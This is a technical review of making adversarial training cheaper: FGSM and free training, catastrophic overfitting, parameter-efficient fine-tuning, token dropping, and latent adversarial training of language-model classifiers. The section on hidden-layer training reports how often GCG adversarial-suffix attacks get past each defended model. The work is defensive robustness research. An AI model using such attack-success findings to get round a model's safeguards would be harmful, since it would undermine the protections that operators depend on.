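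The random start needs no extra pass through the network. On Swin-B, Zhao and Bagchi measured 231.2 minutes with it and 230.7 without. However, random starts only delay catastrophic overfitting, according to earlier experiments cited in *Fast Propagation is Better* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023). A later variant, N-FGSM, uses noise of up to twice ε and doesn't clip the result. It is more stable, but according to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), it also fails at larger perturbation budgets.

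### Free training

Even FGSM uses two backward passes per update, one for the pixels and one for the parameters. "Free" training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets both gradients from the same pass:

1. Run the network forward on the perturbed images, then backward to get the gradients of the pixels and of the trainable parameters.
2. Use the first to change the perturbation and the second to change the parameters.
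3. Repeat on the same batch m times, keeping the perturbation, then go on to the next batch.

The program divides the number of epochs by m, so the whole run has as many passes as ordinary training. Each pass requires F + G + W when all weights are trainable and F + G when training small modules at every depth. Training only the head also requires F + G, because the gradient must now reach the pixels in every pass.

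| Units per parameter update | All weights | Modules at every depth | Head only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| FGSM | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Free training | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Freezing the backbone saves W/(F + G + W), or about a third, for any m, the same share as in training without an attack. The costs fitted to Zhao and Bagchi's Swin-B timings give a saving of 29%. Rank-32 LoRA on ViT-B would save 27.8%, after subtracting the 5.5% that its own modules add. LoRA can't avoid that overhead by merging BA into the backbone for the attack, because every pass also updates B and A. Linear probing, which is usually faster, takes as long as training modules throughout the network.

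Free training has weaknesses that these units don't measure. Each perturbation step uses a gradient computed before the latest parameter update, and m updates in a row use the same images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) lists benchmark results for small convolutional networks trained from scratch with ε = 8. On CIFAR-10, free training scored 44.34% under AutoAttack, almost the same as multi-step PGD training (44.33%). On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, free training scored 13.51% and PGD training scored 17.04%.

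Random-start FGSM averaged 43.09% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs. Plain FGSM scored 37.28%, but it would have scored near zero if the benchmark had tested the final network instead of the checkpoint with the best validation robustness. None of these runs had a frozen backbone, so the savings above are only a cost calculation.

### FGSM on backbones that are already robust

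Zhao and Bagchi tested FGSM together with parameter-efficient updates. They took Swin-B and ViT-B/16 networks that another group had adversarially trained on ImageNet with ε = 4 and fine-tuned them on five smaller datasets: Caltech256, Stanford Dogs, Oxford Flowers102, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On each dataset, they compared full fine-tuning, linear probing, BitFit and adapters, once with PGD-7 and once with FGSM without a random start.

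| Swin-B on Caltech256, 40 epochs | Minutes | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, all weights | 810.3 | |
| PGD-7, adapters | 796.4 | 1.7% |
| FGSM, all weights | 231.4 | 71.4% |
| FGSM, BitFit | 199.6 | 75.4% |
| FGSM, adapters | 198.3 | 75.5% |
| FGSM, linear probing | 139.8 | 82.7% |

Switching from PGD-7 on all weights to FGSM with adapters saves 612 minutes. Replacing the seven attack steps with one saves 579 of those minutes, and adapters save the other 33, or 14% of the FGSM run on all weights. With PGD-7, adapters saved only 14 minutes. Linear probing shortens the FGSM run by 40%, exactly the reduction expected from the unit count.

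FGSM took about a quarter of PGD-7's time on every dataset. Flowers was an exception to the time savings from adapters. It has only 2,040 training images, and the adapters needed 40 epochs to converge instead of 20. With PGD-7, they took 66.6 minutes, about twice as long as full fine-tuning (33.9 minutes).

The next table gives accuracy under PGD-10 for Swin-B at ε = 8. In each cell, the first number is for training with PGD-7 and the second for training with FGSM.

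| PGD-7 / FGSM | Caltech256 | Dogs | Flowers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 50.2 / 50.1 | 24.5 / 23.8 | 48.4 / 47.4 | 60.1 / 57.6 | 36.2 / 35.7 |
| Linear probing | 53.4 / 52.2 | 34.2 / 33.4 | 41.6 / 40.4 | 35.2 / 32.5 | 24.8 / 23.4 |
| BitFit | 57.4 / 55.5 | 37.2 / 35.9 | 49.7 / 48.8 | 52.7 / 52.3 | 35.3 / 33.0 |
| Adapters | 57.8 / 56.9 | 36.8 / 35.0 | 49.9 / 48.7 | 58.9 / 56.2 | 36.9 / 34.6 |

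On average, FGSM lowered robust accuracy by 1.39 points at ε = 8 and 0.39 points at ε = 4, and raised clean accuracy by 1.21 and 0.35 points. On ViT-B at ε = 8, robust accuracy fell slightly more, by 1.85 points.

The update method often mattered more than the attack. Adapters with FGSM were more robust than full fine-tuning with PGD-7 on Caltech256, Dogs and Flowers, though only barely on Flowers. They were less robust by 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on CIFAR-100. Linear probing was the fastest method in the table, but on CIFAR-10 it was about 25 points less robust than full fine-tuning.

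These figures are slightly optimistic because Zhao and Bagchi reported results from the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the test set. Reporting the best epoch could also hide a collapse later in the run, but they saw none at ε = 4 or ε = 8.

They also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images each from Dogs and Flowers, using the same images for every model. Averaged over the four update methods, FGSM training was 0.1 points worse than PGD-7 on Dogs at ε = 4 and 0.5 points worse at ε = 8. On Flowers the gaps were 0.5 and 0.4 points. These samples are too small to rank methods this close together, but easily large enough to reveal a collapse in robustness. The robustness from FGSM training was therefore not an artifact of testing with PGD.

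### Two-stage training with a robust head

Robust linear initialization (RoLI), a 2024 method, runs adversarial training twice. It first trains only the head, then uses that head as the starting point for fine-tuning the rest of the network. Zhao and Bagchi tried every combination of attacks for the two stages on Stanford Dogs, with full fine-tuning as the second stage. The results for ε = 8 were:

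| Head stage | Full fine-tuning stage | Total minutes | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | PGD-7 | 749.2 | 36.56% |
| PGD-7 | FGSM | 465.2 | 35.47% |
| FGSM | PGD-7 | 466.1 | 37.35% |
| FGSM | FGSM | 181.5 | 35.34% |

Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM in both stages cut the time from 749 to 182 minutes and lowered the score by 1.2 points. If a run must use RoLI, FGSM is worthwhile for the head stage, where PGD-7 took 283 minutes longer and brought no consistent gain.

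On Dogs, RoLI greatly improved full fine-tuning, which reached 24.5% with PGD-7 and an ordinary head. But updating fewer parameters in a single stage did at least as well. BitFit with FGSM reached 35.9% in 97.7 minutes, about half the time of the fastest RoLI run. At ε = 4, linear probing with FGSM reached 69.0% in 68.7 minutes, while RoLI with FGSM in both stages reached 64.6% in 181.8 minutes. The second stage of RoLI seems to undo some of the first stage's gains on this dataset.

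### How catastrophic overfitting shows

A network with catastrophic overfitting has high accuracy under FGSM and almost none under PGD. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM and ε = 16.

| | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
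| Best checkpoint | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 12.63% |
| End of training | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Someone watching only clean and FGSM accuracy would think the run was going very well. The collapse is also fast. In Pan's run with plain FGSM and ε = 8, PGD-10 accuracy on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. When Pan repeated the run with a checkpoint every 25 batches, most of the fall took 75 batches.

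FGSM makes this possible because it moves from the image to the edge of the allowed region in one step, so training never includes the points in between. The network can lower its training loss by learning a curved loss surface, where the loss is low at the image and at the endpoint of the step but high elsewhere. The gradient at the image then no longer points toward harmful perturbations. As a result, FGSM produces easy examples, and training on them resembles ordinary training, which is why clean accuracy goes up.

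*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows this bending directly. An FGSM step of 2/255 fooled a collapsed network much more often than a step of 6/255 in the same direction. The researchers call this *epsilon overfitting* and attribute it to training perturbations that are always large and vary too little.

The proposed remedy, SORA, uses gradients that training already computes to estimate how curved the loss surface is, and shortens the attack step where the curvature is high. It also draws a random step size for each pixel. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM collapsed to 1.90%. An ablation on the same dataset only partly supports the idea that variety is what matters. Removing the random step sizes barely changed PGD-10 accuracy (45.56% to 45.35%), but removing the adaptive step length lowered it to 17.23%.

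Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. On their account, the network learns to recognize the FGSM perturbation and uses it to predict the label. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images helped only briefly before the collapse returned.

Pan investigated why training doesn't recover after the weights collapse. He compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from recent batches, which was still robust. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. The loss therefore provides almost no signal for moving the weights back toward the average.

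These accounts are compatible. The first concerns the shape of the loss around an image, the second what the network learns from the perturbation, and the third why the optimizer stays there. The supporting experiments mostly used small convolutional networks trained from scratch, so they don't establish how a mostly frozen Transformer behaves.

### The perturbation budget at which each method fails

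Zhao and Bagchi increased ε for Swin-B on Caltech256 to find out where FGSM training fails. The table gives the best PGD-10 accuracy during each run, again with PGD-7 training first and FGSM training second.

| PGD-7 / FGSM | ε = 12 | ε = 16 | ε = 24 | FGSM first collapses at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 40.9 / 37.7 | 34.5 / 24.5 | 2.9 / 9.1 | 12 |
| Adapters | 46.1 / 41.5 | 37.1 / 26.9 | 25.7 / 5.9 | 16 |
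| BitFit | 45.0 / 39.4 | 35.4 / 24.1 | 23.7 / 9.1 | 24 |
| Linear probing | not reported | 31.1 / 27.2 | 17.8 / 11.9 | no collapse up to 32 |

FGSM training can avoid collapse and still do much worse than PGD training. BitFit was stable at ε = 16 but scored 11 points lower with FGSM than with PGD-7. Linear probing never collapsed, but at ε = 32 it scored 5.0% with FGSM and 10.9% with PGD-7. Zhao and Bagchi attribute this gap to FGSM being a weaker attack. As ε grows, the FGSM perturbation becomes less like the one PGD-7 finds, so the network trains on easier examples.

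Most image papers use ε = 4 or ε = 8, where all four methods were stable. The sweep is mainly useful for measuring how far above these values each method stays stable. Full fine-tuning failed at the next value tested above 8, so a harder dataset or a higher learning rate might make it fail at ε = 8 too. BitFit and linear probing have a wider margin.

### GradAlign and a doubtful comparison

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced in 2020, tries to prevent the bending of the loss surface. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

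$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

η is random noise within the perturbation budget. The penalty is zero when the input gradient has the same direction at both points, as it would on a surface linear in the pixels. In Zhao and Bagchi's runs at ε = 8, GradAlign raised the average training time by 51%, from 191.8 to 289.8 minutes, but average robust accuracy was 53.68% with or without it. They conclude that robust fine-tuning doesn't need the penalty.

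The timings cast doubt on this test. The penalty can change the weights only if the code differentiates the input gradient with respect to the parameters, which requires another backward pass through the graph of the first. That should take considerably longer than computing one extra input gradient. But GradAlign added 97 minutes to full fine-tuning, linear probing and BitFit, and 100 minutes to adapters, which is almost exactly the time of one attack step for each method. The code may therefore have computed the penalty without passing its gradient to the weights, in which case GradAlign could not have had any effect.

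This is only an inference from the running times, but the practical conclusion doesn't depend on it, because plain FGSM didn't collapse at ε = 8 and GradAlign therefore had nothing to fix. The result is weak evidence about GradAlign at larger values of ε or on other backbones. A second attack step adds the same 97 minutes and has better evidence behind it.

### Does a smaller update regularize training?

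Zhao and Bagchi suggest that parameter-efficient methods are more stable because they restrict how far the features can move, which keeps the network away from the collapsed solution. The ε sweep supports this, since the methods that change the network less withstood larger budgets, and all four cases used the same backbone, dataset and attack. However, Zhao and Bagchi report a single figure for each setting, and collapse can depend on the random seed, so repeated runs would make the evidence stronger.

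But every backbone in the experiment was already robust, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a small update from the effect of a robust start. In linear probing, the head is linear, so nearly all the curvature of the loss surface has to come from the frozen backbone. A robust backbone's features change smoothly within the perturbation budget whatever the head, but an ordinary backbone's features may change erratically, and freezing it would preserve that too.

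A restricted update suits a robust backbone because it tends to preserve the robustness already there. An ordinary backbone starts with almost no robustness and has to acquire it during training, so restricting changes to its features could make that harder.

Some evidence suggests that much of the stability comes from starting with a robust model. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, was stable at ε = 8 in Zhao and Bagchi's runs. When they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the same dataset with FGSM, its PGD accuracy ended near zero. The two runs also differ in architecture, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference.

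Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues provide a closer comparison in *Blacksmith* (2023). They fine-tuned all the weights of ViT-B on CIFAR-10, apparently without robust pretraining, and ran each setting with three seeds. The table gives accuracy under a 30-step PGD attack.

| Training attack | ε = 8 | ε = 10 | ε = 14 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.9 ± 14.1 | 22.6 ± 16.1 | 11.2 ± 8.7 | 16.4 ± 2.2 |
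| FGSM, random start | 43.2 ± 0.9 | 8.9 ± 12.5 | 16.3 ± 11.6 | 7.6 ± 10.8 |
| N-FGSM | 31.4 ± 22.2 | 26.3 ± 18.6 | 20.8 ± 6.1 | 21.3 ± 1.2 |
| PGD-2 | 43.5 ± 0.1 | 35.9 ± 0.2 | 26.7 ± 0.4 | 15.9 ± 11.2 |

The mean and spread for FGSM at ε = 8 are consistent with two runs at zero and one near 30%, and those for N-FGSM with one run at zero and two near 47%. So fine-tuning a pretrained Vision Transformer does not by itself prevent such failures, even at the usual perturbation budget.

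PGD-2 stayed robust through ε = 14 but probably failed in one of three runs at ε = 16. Training took 19,921 seconds with PGD-2, compared with 14,315 with FGSM and 63,649 with PGD-10. Salmani and colleagues' method, Blacksmith, switches at random between FGSM on the whole network and a two-step attack that uses only the lower half. It matched PGD-2's robustness in 14,137 seconds and didn't collapse in any of their runs.

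The sweep therefore supports only the claim that training fewer parameters makes FGSM more stable on a robust backbone. This may not hold for an ordinary backbone. Zhao and Bagchi also didn't test LoRA, which can change every large matrix in the network and may behave more like full fine-tuning than like BitFit.

### LoRA on ordinary backbones

A limited literature search found no study that trained LoRA, adapters or prompts on an ordinary backbone with a new FGSM attack on every batch, then tested the model with AutoAttack. One may exist, and two studies with LoRA are similar.

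Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, trained LoRA on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's ordinary pretraining doesn't include an attack. They varied a setting τ, which appears to be the number of attack steps before each update. These are their ImageNet results with ViT-B/16 and 16 training images per class:

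| | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA without an attack | 73.4% | 14.6% | 5.5% |
| τ = 1 | 72.0% | 44.4% | 30.2% |
| τ = 2 | 72.0% | 46.9% | 48.7% |
| τ = 10 | 67.0% | 54.7% | 57.6% |

With τ = 1, accuracy under PGD was far from zero but 14 points below accuracy under FGSM. A second step raised PGD accuracy by 18 points with no real loss of clean accuracy. On DTD, a dataset of textures, PGD accuracy was 15.8% with one step, 31.0% with two and 58.7% with ten. LoRA on an ordinary backbone thus gained much more from extra attack steps than Zhao and Bagchi's robust backbones did.

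These figures call for some caution because, at τ = 2 and above, the networks resisted PGD better than FGSM, so the PGD test was probably weak or used a smaller budget. The training attack also differs from FGSM. The published algorithm keeps the perturbation from one iteration to the next and adds a gradient step to it, whereas FGSM starts from the original image each time and moves every pixel by the full ε.

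In *Elytra*, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA on ordinary ViT-B and Swin-B networks that classify traffic signs. They computed the adversarial images once, against the network before LoRA training, and reused them. This requires one attack per image for the whole run instead of one per epoch, but the images aren't updated as LoRA changes the network.

Training LoRA on FGSM images raised ViT-B's accuracy on AutoAttack images from 73.65% to 90.70%. The test images also seem to come from an attack on the original network. An attacker with access to the updated network could make new ones, so 90.70% is not robust accuracy in the usual sense. The method may help against a fixed set of known adversarial images, but its results don't show whether FGSM training with LoRA is stable.

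### Monitoring a single-step run

A second attack step reduces the risk of relying on only one, and it adds little training time compared with PGD-7. The PGD-2 times below are estimates that add the measured time of one attack step to the times of Zhao and Bagchi's FGSM runs.

| Swin-B on Caltech256, minutes | FGSM | PGD-2 (estimate) | PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 231 | 328 | 810 |
| Adapters | 198 | 298 | 796 |
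| Linear probing | 140 | 236 | 719 |

For an ordinary backbone, or for ε above 8, it makes sense to start with at least two steps. FGSM is a reasonable first choice for a robust backbone at ε = 4 or ε = 8, with the following checks:

1. Set aside some training images for validation. After every epoch, attack them with PGD-10, using the same images and the same random starts each time.
2. Save the trainable parameters and the optimizer state after every epoch.
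3. Raise an alarm if PGD-10 accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far.
4. After an alarm, go back to the best checkpoint. If the run was nearly finished, stop there. Otherwise continue with PGD-2, using a step size of ε/2.
5. If PGD-2 also sets off the alarm, use more steps.
6. Test the final network with AutoAttack on images that played no part in these decisions.

The 8-point threshold comes from Pan, who checked 1,000 images per epoch. Over 600 epochs of training without collapse, PGD-10 accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best value. In the first epoch of every collapse, it fell at least 9.6 points. Pan used ResNet-18 and a modified form of FGSM, so the threshold may need adjusting for other networks.

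The check needs enough attack steps to detect the collapse. During the collapse in Pan's run, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 fell. FGSM accuracy is unsuitable as a check for the same reason, since FGSM takes only one step.

Returning to a checkpoint without changing the attack is unlikely to work for long. Pan's method resets the weights to their running average after an alarm, which allowed his modified training to recover. With plain FGSM, however, the average drifted toward the collapsed solution, and a version with no limit on resets triggered 68 of them in 100 epochs. For PGD-2, the smaller step size comes from Salmani and colleagues. At ε = 10, steps of ε/2 gave 35.9% robust accuracy, compared with 33.3% for steps of ε.

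Early stopping alone is enough only when ε is close to the value at which FGSM training starts to fail. With full fine-tuning, Zhao and Bagchi's best FGSM checkpoint was 3.2 points less robust than their best PGD-7 checkpoint at ε = 12, and 10 points less robust at ε = 16.

PertAlign, a measure that Teymourian and colleagues introduced with SORA, gives an earlier warning. It is the cosine between the input gradient from the attack and the input gradient on the finished adversarial images. In their example, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

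They describe PertAlign as free because the update computes the second gradient anyway. This is nearly true for full fine-tuning and for modules at every depth. In linear probing, where the update doesn't backpropagate through the backbone, PertAlign would add G to every update and increase the compute for an FGSM run by a third, so the PGD check is the better choice.

How much compute the PGD check adds to an epoch, relative to training, depends on the size of the dataset. PGD-10 takes 10(F + G) + F, or 21 units per image, while a training step with FGSM and modules at every depth takes 4. With v validation images and n training images, the check therefore increases each epoch's compute by a fraction 5.25v/n. For 1,000 validation images and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the increase is 10.5%. Zhao and Bagchi's timings imply that a check on Swin-B takes about one minute, compared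 with ten minutes for an epoch with adapters.

For smaller datasets, checking 1,000 images each epoch would take too much compute. Checking 250 each epoch, and repeating the check with 1,000 only when the result looks bad, takes less and adds about 2.6% on CIFAR-10. The smaller check is less sensitive to small declines, but it would still reveal a collapse of 40 points.

Even a run that collapses takes much less time than PGD-7. Suppose FGSM training with adapters on Caltech256 collapses in epoch 21 of 40. The first 21 epochs take 104 minutes, and repeating the failed epoch and finishing with PGD-2 takes another 149. Checks on 250 images add about 11 minutes, which brings the total to 264 minutes, a third of the 796 that PGD-7 took.

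## Making each pass through the backbone cheaper

Freezing the backbone removes W, and a shorter attack reduces the number of passes, but each remaining pass still takes as much compute as before. With PGD-7 and small modules at every depth, freezing reduces a training step from 17 units of compute to 16, all of them F or G. Cutting the compute of every pass by 40% would save another 6.4 units.

These methods reduce the computation per pass by running the attack on fewer tokens, fewer layers, or a smaller network, or by reusing gradients from an earlier pass. The resulting perturbations may differ from those an attacker would find against the full network, so the time saved means little unless robustness is also tested on that network.

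### Dropping tokens

The linear layers of a Vision Transformer apply the same computation to every token, and attention accepts any number of tokens, so removing tokens reduces the compute for each pass without changing any weights. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) uses this in a method called attention-guided adversarial training (AGAT).

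In an attention layer, each output token is a weighted average of the input tokens. AGAT adds up the weights each input token receives to measure how much it influences the others, then keeps the 90% of tokens with the highest totals. It always keeps the classification token. Because every layer drops tokens this way, the last of ViT-B's 12 layers processes 31% of the tokens, and the average over all layers is about 60%. For a 224-pixel image, the forward pass falls 42%, from 17.5 to 10.1 billion operations. The backward pass shrinks with it, so the share of computation saved is about the same for any number of attack steps.

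AGAT drops a token only after the attention layer has mixed its content into the other tokens, so gradients can still reach the pixels of every patch. Dropping patches at random before the first layer instead leaves their pixels with no gradient, so the attack can't improve the perturbation there.

Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B on ImageNet for 300 epochs with random-start FGSM and compared the two ways of dropping tokens. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD-100 for networks trained and tested at ε = 2 and ε = 4.

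| ViT-B on ImageNet | Hours | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 86 | 50.06% | 33.39% |
| Random dropping | 55 | 36.81% | 30.01% |
| AGAT | 56 | 51.11% | 34.78% |

Training time fell by 35%, somewhat less than the number of operations did. On the very small LeViT-128, AGAT halved the operations but cut training time only from 12 hours to 10. When AGAT dropped enough tokens to cut operations by 60% on ViT-B, accuracy at ε = 4 fell from 34.78% to 32.90%.

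AGAT's slight gain in robustness is probably due in part to a weak baseline. Wu and colleagues repeated training without dropping tokens three times and found it very unstable, with accuracy sometimes falling to zero, whereas dropping tokens made it more stable. Training with a multi-step attack needs less stabilizing, so dropping tokens there may only do harm.

Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest this. They combined AGAT with full fine-tuning, LoRA and FullLoRA on ViT-B and CIFAR-10. Their standard training attack in this setting is PGD-10 at ε = 8.

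| ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | Hours | Hours with AGAT | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with AGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 11.17 | 5.76 | 48.26% | 42.86% |
| LoRA | 8.10 | 3.81 | 45.13% | 39.68% |
| FullLoRA | 8.38 | 3.93 | 46.94% | 41.03% |

AGAT cut the time by about half but lowered robust accuracy by 5.4 to 5.9 points. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, robust accuracy fell by 7.0 points when all weights were trained and by 5.1 with FullLoRA. With full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.83% to 87.42%, as one would expect from training on weaker attacks. The time savings exceed 42%, so these runs may have dropped more tokens than Wu and colleagues did.

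With AGAT in place, switching from full fine-tuning to FullLoRA probably saves only about five minutes, and robust accuracy falls by 1.8 points. Yuan and colleagues' reported times show a further 32% saving, but their attack loop probably computes unused weight gradients when all weights are trainable. The correction that reduced their 11.17 hours to 7.8 would reduce the 5.76 hours for full fine-tuning with AGAT to 4.0. The main reason to use FullLoRA would then be its smaller set of trained weights.

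AGAT chooses tokens again in every pass, so the choice reflects the current LoRA weights. Dropping tokens also reduces activation memory, but AGAT needs the attention weights, which fused routines such as FlashAttention don't normally return. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10, storing them takes 12 × 65 = 780 numbers per token in each block, about as many as another copy of the token. At 197 tokens per image, it takes about three times as many, which offsets more of the memory saved. Wu and colleagues tested AGAT only on networks in which every token attends to every other, and left Swin, which limits attention to windows, for later work.

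### Attacking a hidden layer

An attack that perturbs a hidden layer directly doesn't need gradients for the layers underneath. This is common for language models, where the input is a sequence of discrete words and a pixel-style attack is impossible. He and colleagues compared four ways to train classifiers against attacks that add a suffix to the text:

- R2D2 searches for real adversarial suffixes and trains all the weights on them.
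- Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the token embeddings and trains LoRA modules.
- Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden states of a middle layer and trains all the weights.
- LAT-ReFT, their own method, also perturbs hidden states but trains a single representation fine-tuning module in one layer. It runs the attack on a pruned copy of the network.

The next table gives the estimated operations per 512-token training example, in trillions, and the success rate of the greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack. GCG uses gradients to pick promising replacement tokens, then tests them in the full model. The task was to classify film reviews from the IMDB dataset as positive or negative.

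| Operations / GCG success | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – / 97% | – / 99% | – / 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750 / 58% | 331 / 35% | 162 / 19% |
| CAT | 184.5 / 8% | 75.9 / 35% | 32.2 / 19% |
| LAT | 167.0 / 2% | 66.4 / 10% | 28.6 / 14% |
| LAT-ReFT | 139.8 / 15% | 39.2 / 26% | 19.6 / 33% |

LAT-ReFT trains between 0.007% and 0.02% of the parameters and takes 29.6% fewer operations than LAT on average. The reduction is 16% on Llama, 41% on Qwen and 31% on Pythia. GCG attacks succeeded more often against LAT-ReFT than against LAT on all three models.

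CAT used more compute than LAT here, but it ran ten attack steps and LAT ran eight. With eight steps, CAT would take about 154 trillion operations on Llama, fewer than LAT. R2D2 used far more compute than either because each GCG round tries 128 candidate suffixes. This search accounted for more than 97% of R2D2's compute.

The formulas of He and colleagues make it possible to trace the savings. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. On Pythia, LAT takes 42.7ND and LAT-ReFT takes 29.2ND. The difference of 13.5ND has four sources:

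| Source of the saving on Pythia | Operations |
|---|---|
| Attack on the pruned copy | 5.3ND |
| No weight gradients for the backbone | 4.0ND |
| Update's backward passes end at the module in layer 12 | 2.2ND |
| One forward pass fewer | 2.0ND |

Freezing removes 4ND instead of 2ND because each update trains on both the clean and the perturbed text. LAT uses the extra forward pass in the last row only to read the shape of the hidden states, so better code could remove it from LAT too. On Qwen, part of the 41% comes from LAT-ReFT attacking layer 18 of 36 while LAT attacked layer 8, which makes each backward pass of the attack shorter for LAT-ReFT.

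The Llama figure matches the formulas exactly if the attack runs on the full-size, unpruned model. With a quarter of the feed-forward neurons removed, the same formulas give about 118 trillion operations, and the saving over LAT would be 29% instead of 16%. Either that run didn't use a pruned copy or the estimate doesn't account for the pruning.

### Starting the forward pass at the attacked layer

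Attacking a hidden layer can save more compute than He and colleagues estimate. They count F + ρG for each attack step, where ρ is the fraction of layers above the attacked one, because the forward pass starts from the text every time. But the perturbation enters above the lower layers, so their output is the same in all K steps. A program could store that output once and start each attack step from it, which would reduce the compute per step to ρ(F + G).

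For LAT-ReFT on Qwen, where ρ is 0.47, this would cut another 27% from the training step. It would help less on Pythia, where the attack enters at layer 4 of 24.

A frozen backbone also makes it possible to cache hidden states. In LAT-ReFT, the trainable module is never below the attacked layer, so the clean hidden states that the attack starts from stay the same throughout training. The program could compute them in the first epoch and read them from disk afterwards. The same caching works for ordinary linear probing, but not when the attack is on the pixels. For 20,000 texts of 512 tokens and a width of 2,048, the hidden states take about 42 GB in 16-bit precision. He and colleagues didn't test either shortcut.

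### Measured time and memory

He and colleagues also measured the training step on H200 GPUs, with eight attack steps for every method.

| | Pythia-1.4B, seconds | Pythia-1.4B, peak | Qwen2.5-3B, seconds | Qwen2.5-3B, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 0.791 | 25.29 GB | 0.861 | 51.18 GB |
| LAT | 0.652 | 25.39 GB | 0.647 | 56.44 GB |
| LAT-ReFT | 0.444 | 11.01 GB | 0.565 | 14.77 GB |

LAT-ReFT took 31.8% less time per step than LAT on Pythia and 12.7% less on Qwen. The Pythia result agrees with the operation count, but the expected reduction on Qwen was 41%. He et al. attribute the gap to fixed overhead, such as starting GPU operations and moving data. Peak memory fell by 56.6% on Pythia and 73.8% on Qwen.

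CAT trains less than 1% of the parameters, yet on Pythia it used almost exactly as much memory as LAT, which trains all of them. This is surprising because freezing layers should reduce the activations stored in each pass. For a batch of 8 × 512 tokens on Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 blocks of width 2,048, a rough estimate from the activation counts for a standard block is about 6.4 GB per pass in 16-bit precision if the update needs every layer's input, and about 4.0 GB if the layers are frozen.

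| Pythia-1.4B | Weights, gradients, optimizer | Activations | Total | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 10.5 GB | 12.9 GB | 23 GB | 25.4 GB |
| CAT | 2.7 GB | 13.0 GB | 16 GB | 25.3 GB |
| LAT-ReFT | 4.8 GB | 3.7 GB | 8 GB | 11.0 GB |

The estimate assumes that the optimizer keeps its values in 16 bits, that both passes of the update are in memory at once, and that the pruned copy has its own weights. It is fairly close for LAT and LAT-ReFT. LAT-ReFT saves so much memory because its only trainable module is halfway up the network. During the update, PyTorch stores no activations for the frozen layers below the module and can discard the inputs of the linear layers above it. CAT has LoRA modules throughout the network and attacks the embeddings at the bottom, so it must store about as many activations as full training.

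That explains why CAT needs more memory than LAT-ReFT, but not why it needs as much as LAT. Freezing should still have saved nearly 8 GB of gradients and optimizer state. The measured peak is about 10 GB above the estimate, and He and colleagues give no breakdown. The LoRA code may have made extra copies of the activations. In their main experiments, CAT ran on a backbone quantized to 4 bits. If the timed runs did too, converting the weights back would also have taken memory.

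CAT's running time also suggests that its code is inefficient. With eight attack steps, it needs 6% fewer operations than LAT on Pythia but took 21% longer. CAT's failure to save memory is therefore weak evidence about LoRA in general.

### What hidden-layer training leaves out

An attacker changes words, so training on hidden perturbations works only if real attacks produce similar changes at the chosen layer, and there is no equivalent of the pixel budget ε to guarantee this. In separate runs on Pythia, He and colleagues compared the methods on two more tasks, spam filtering (EnronSpam) and checking whether two short strings match (PasswordMatch).

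| GCG success on Pythia-1.4B | EnronSpam | PasswordMatch |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96% | 92% |
| R2D2 | 11% | 4% |
| LAT | 29% | 88% |
| LAT-ReFT | 8% | 52% |

On PasswordMatch, LAT was almost useless and R2D2 worked well. Its inputs have only 12 to 20 tokens, so a ten-token suffix changes a large part of the text. He and colleagues conclude that hidden-layer training transfers poorly to suffixes about as long as the input. R2D2 avoids the problem because it trains on real suffixes.

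The choice of which tokens to apply the module to also matters. On IMDB with Pythia, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the module was applied only to the last token, and 26% when it was applied to the last 20. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to the last one, so correcting the last token alone misses information copied there later. The defense reduced attack success from 58% to 34% when the attacker inserted tokens near the end of the text, but only from 26% to 24% when they were inserted at the start.

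Shrinking the module further would save little computation and leave the model more vulnerable to attack. Even at rank 64, the module has only 0.007% of the parameters, so its own computation is negligible. On Llama, GCG attacks succeeded 94% of the time at rank 4, 56% at rank 32 and 15% at rank 64.

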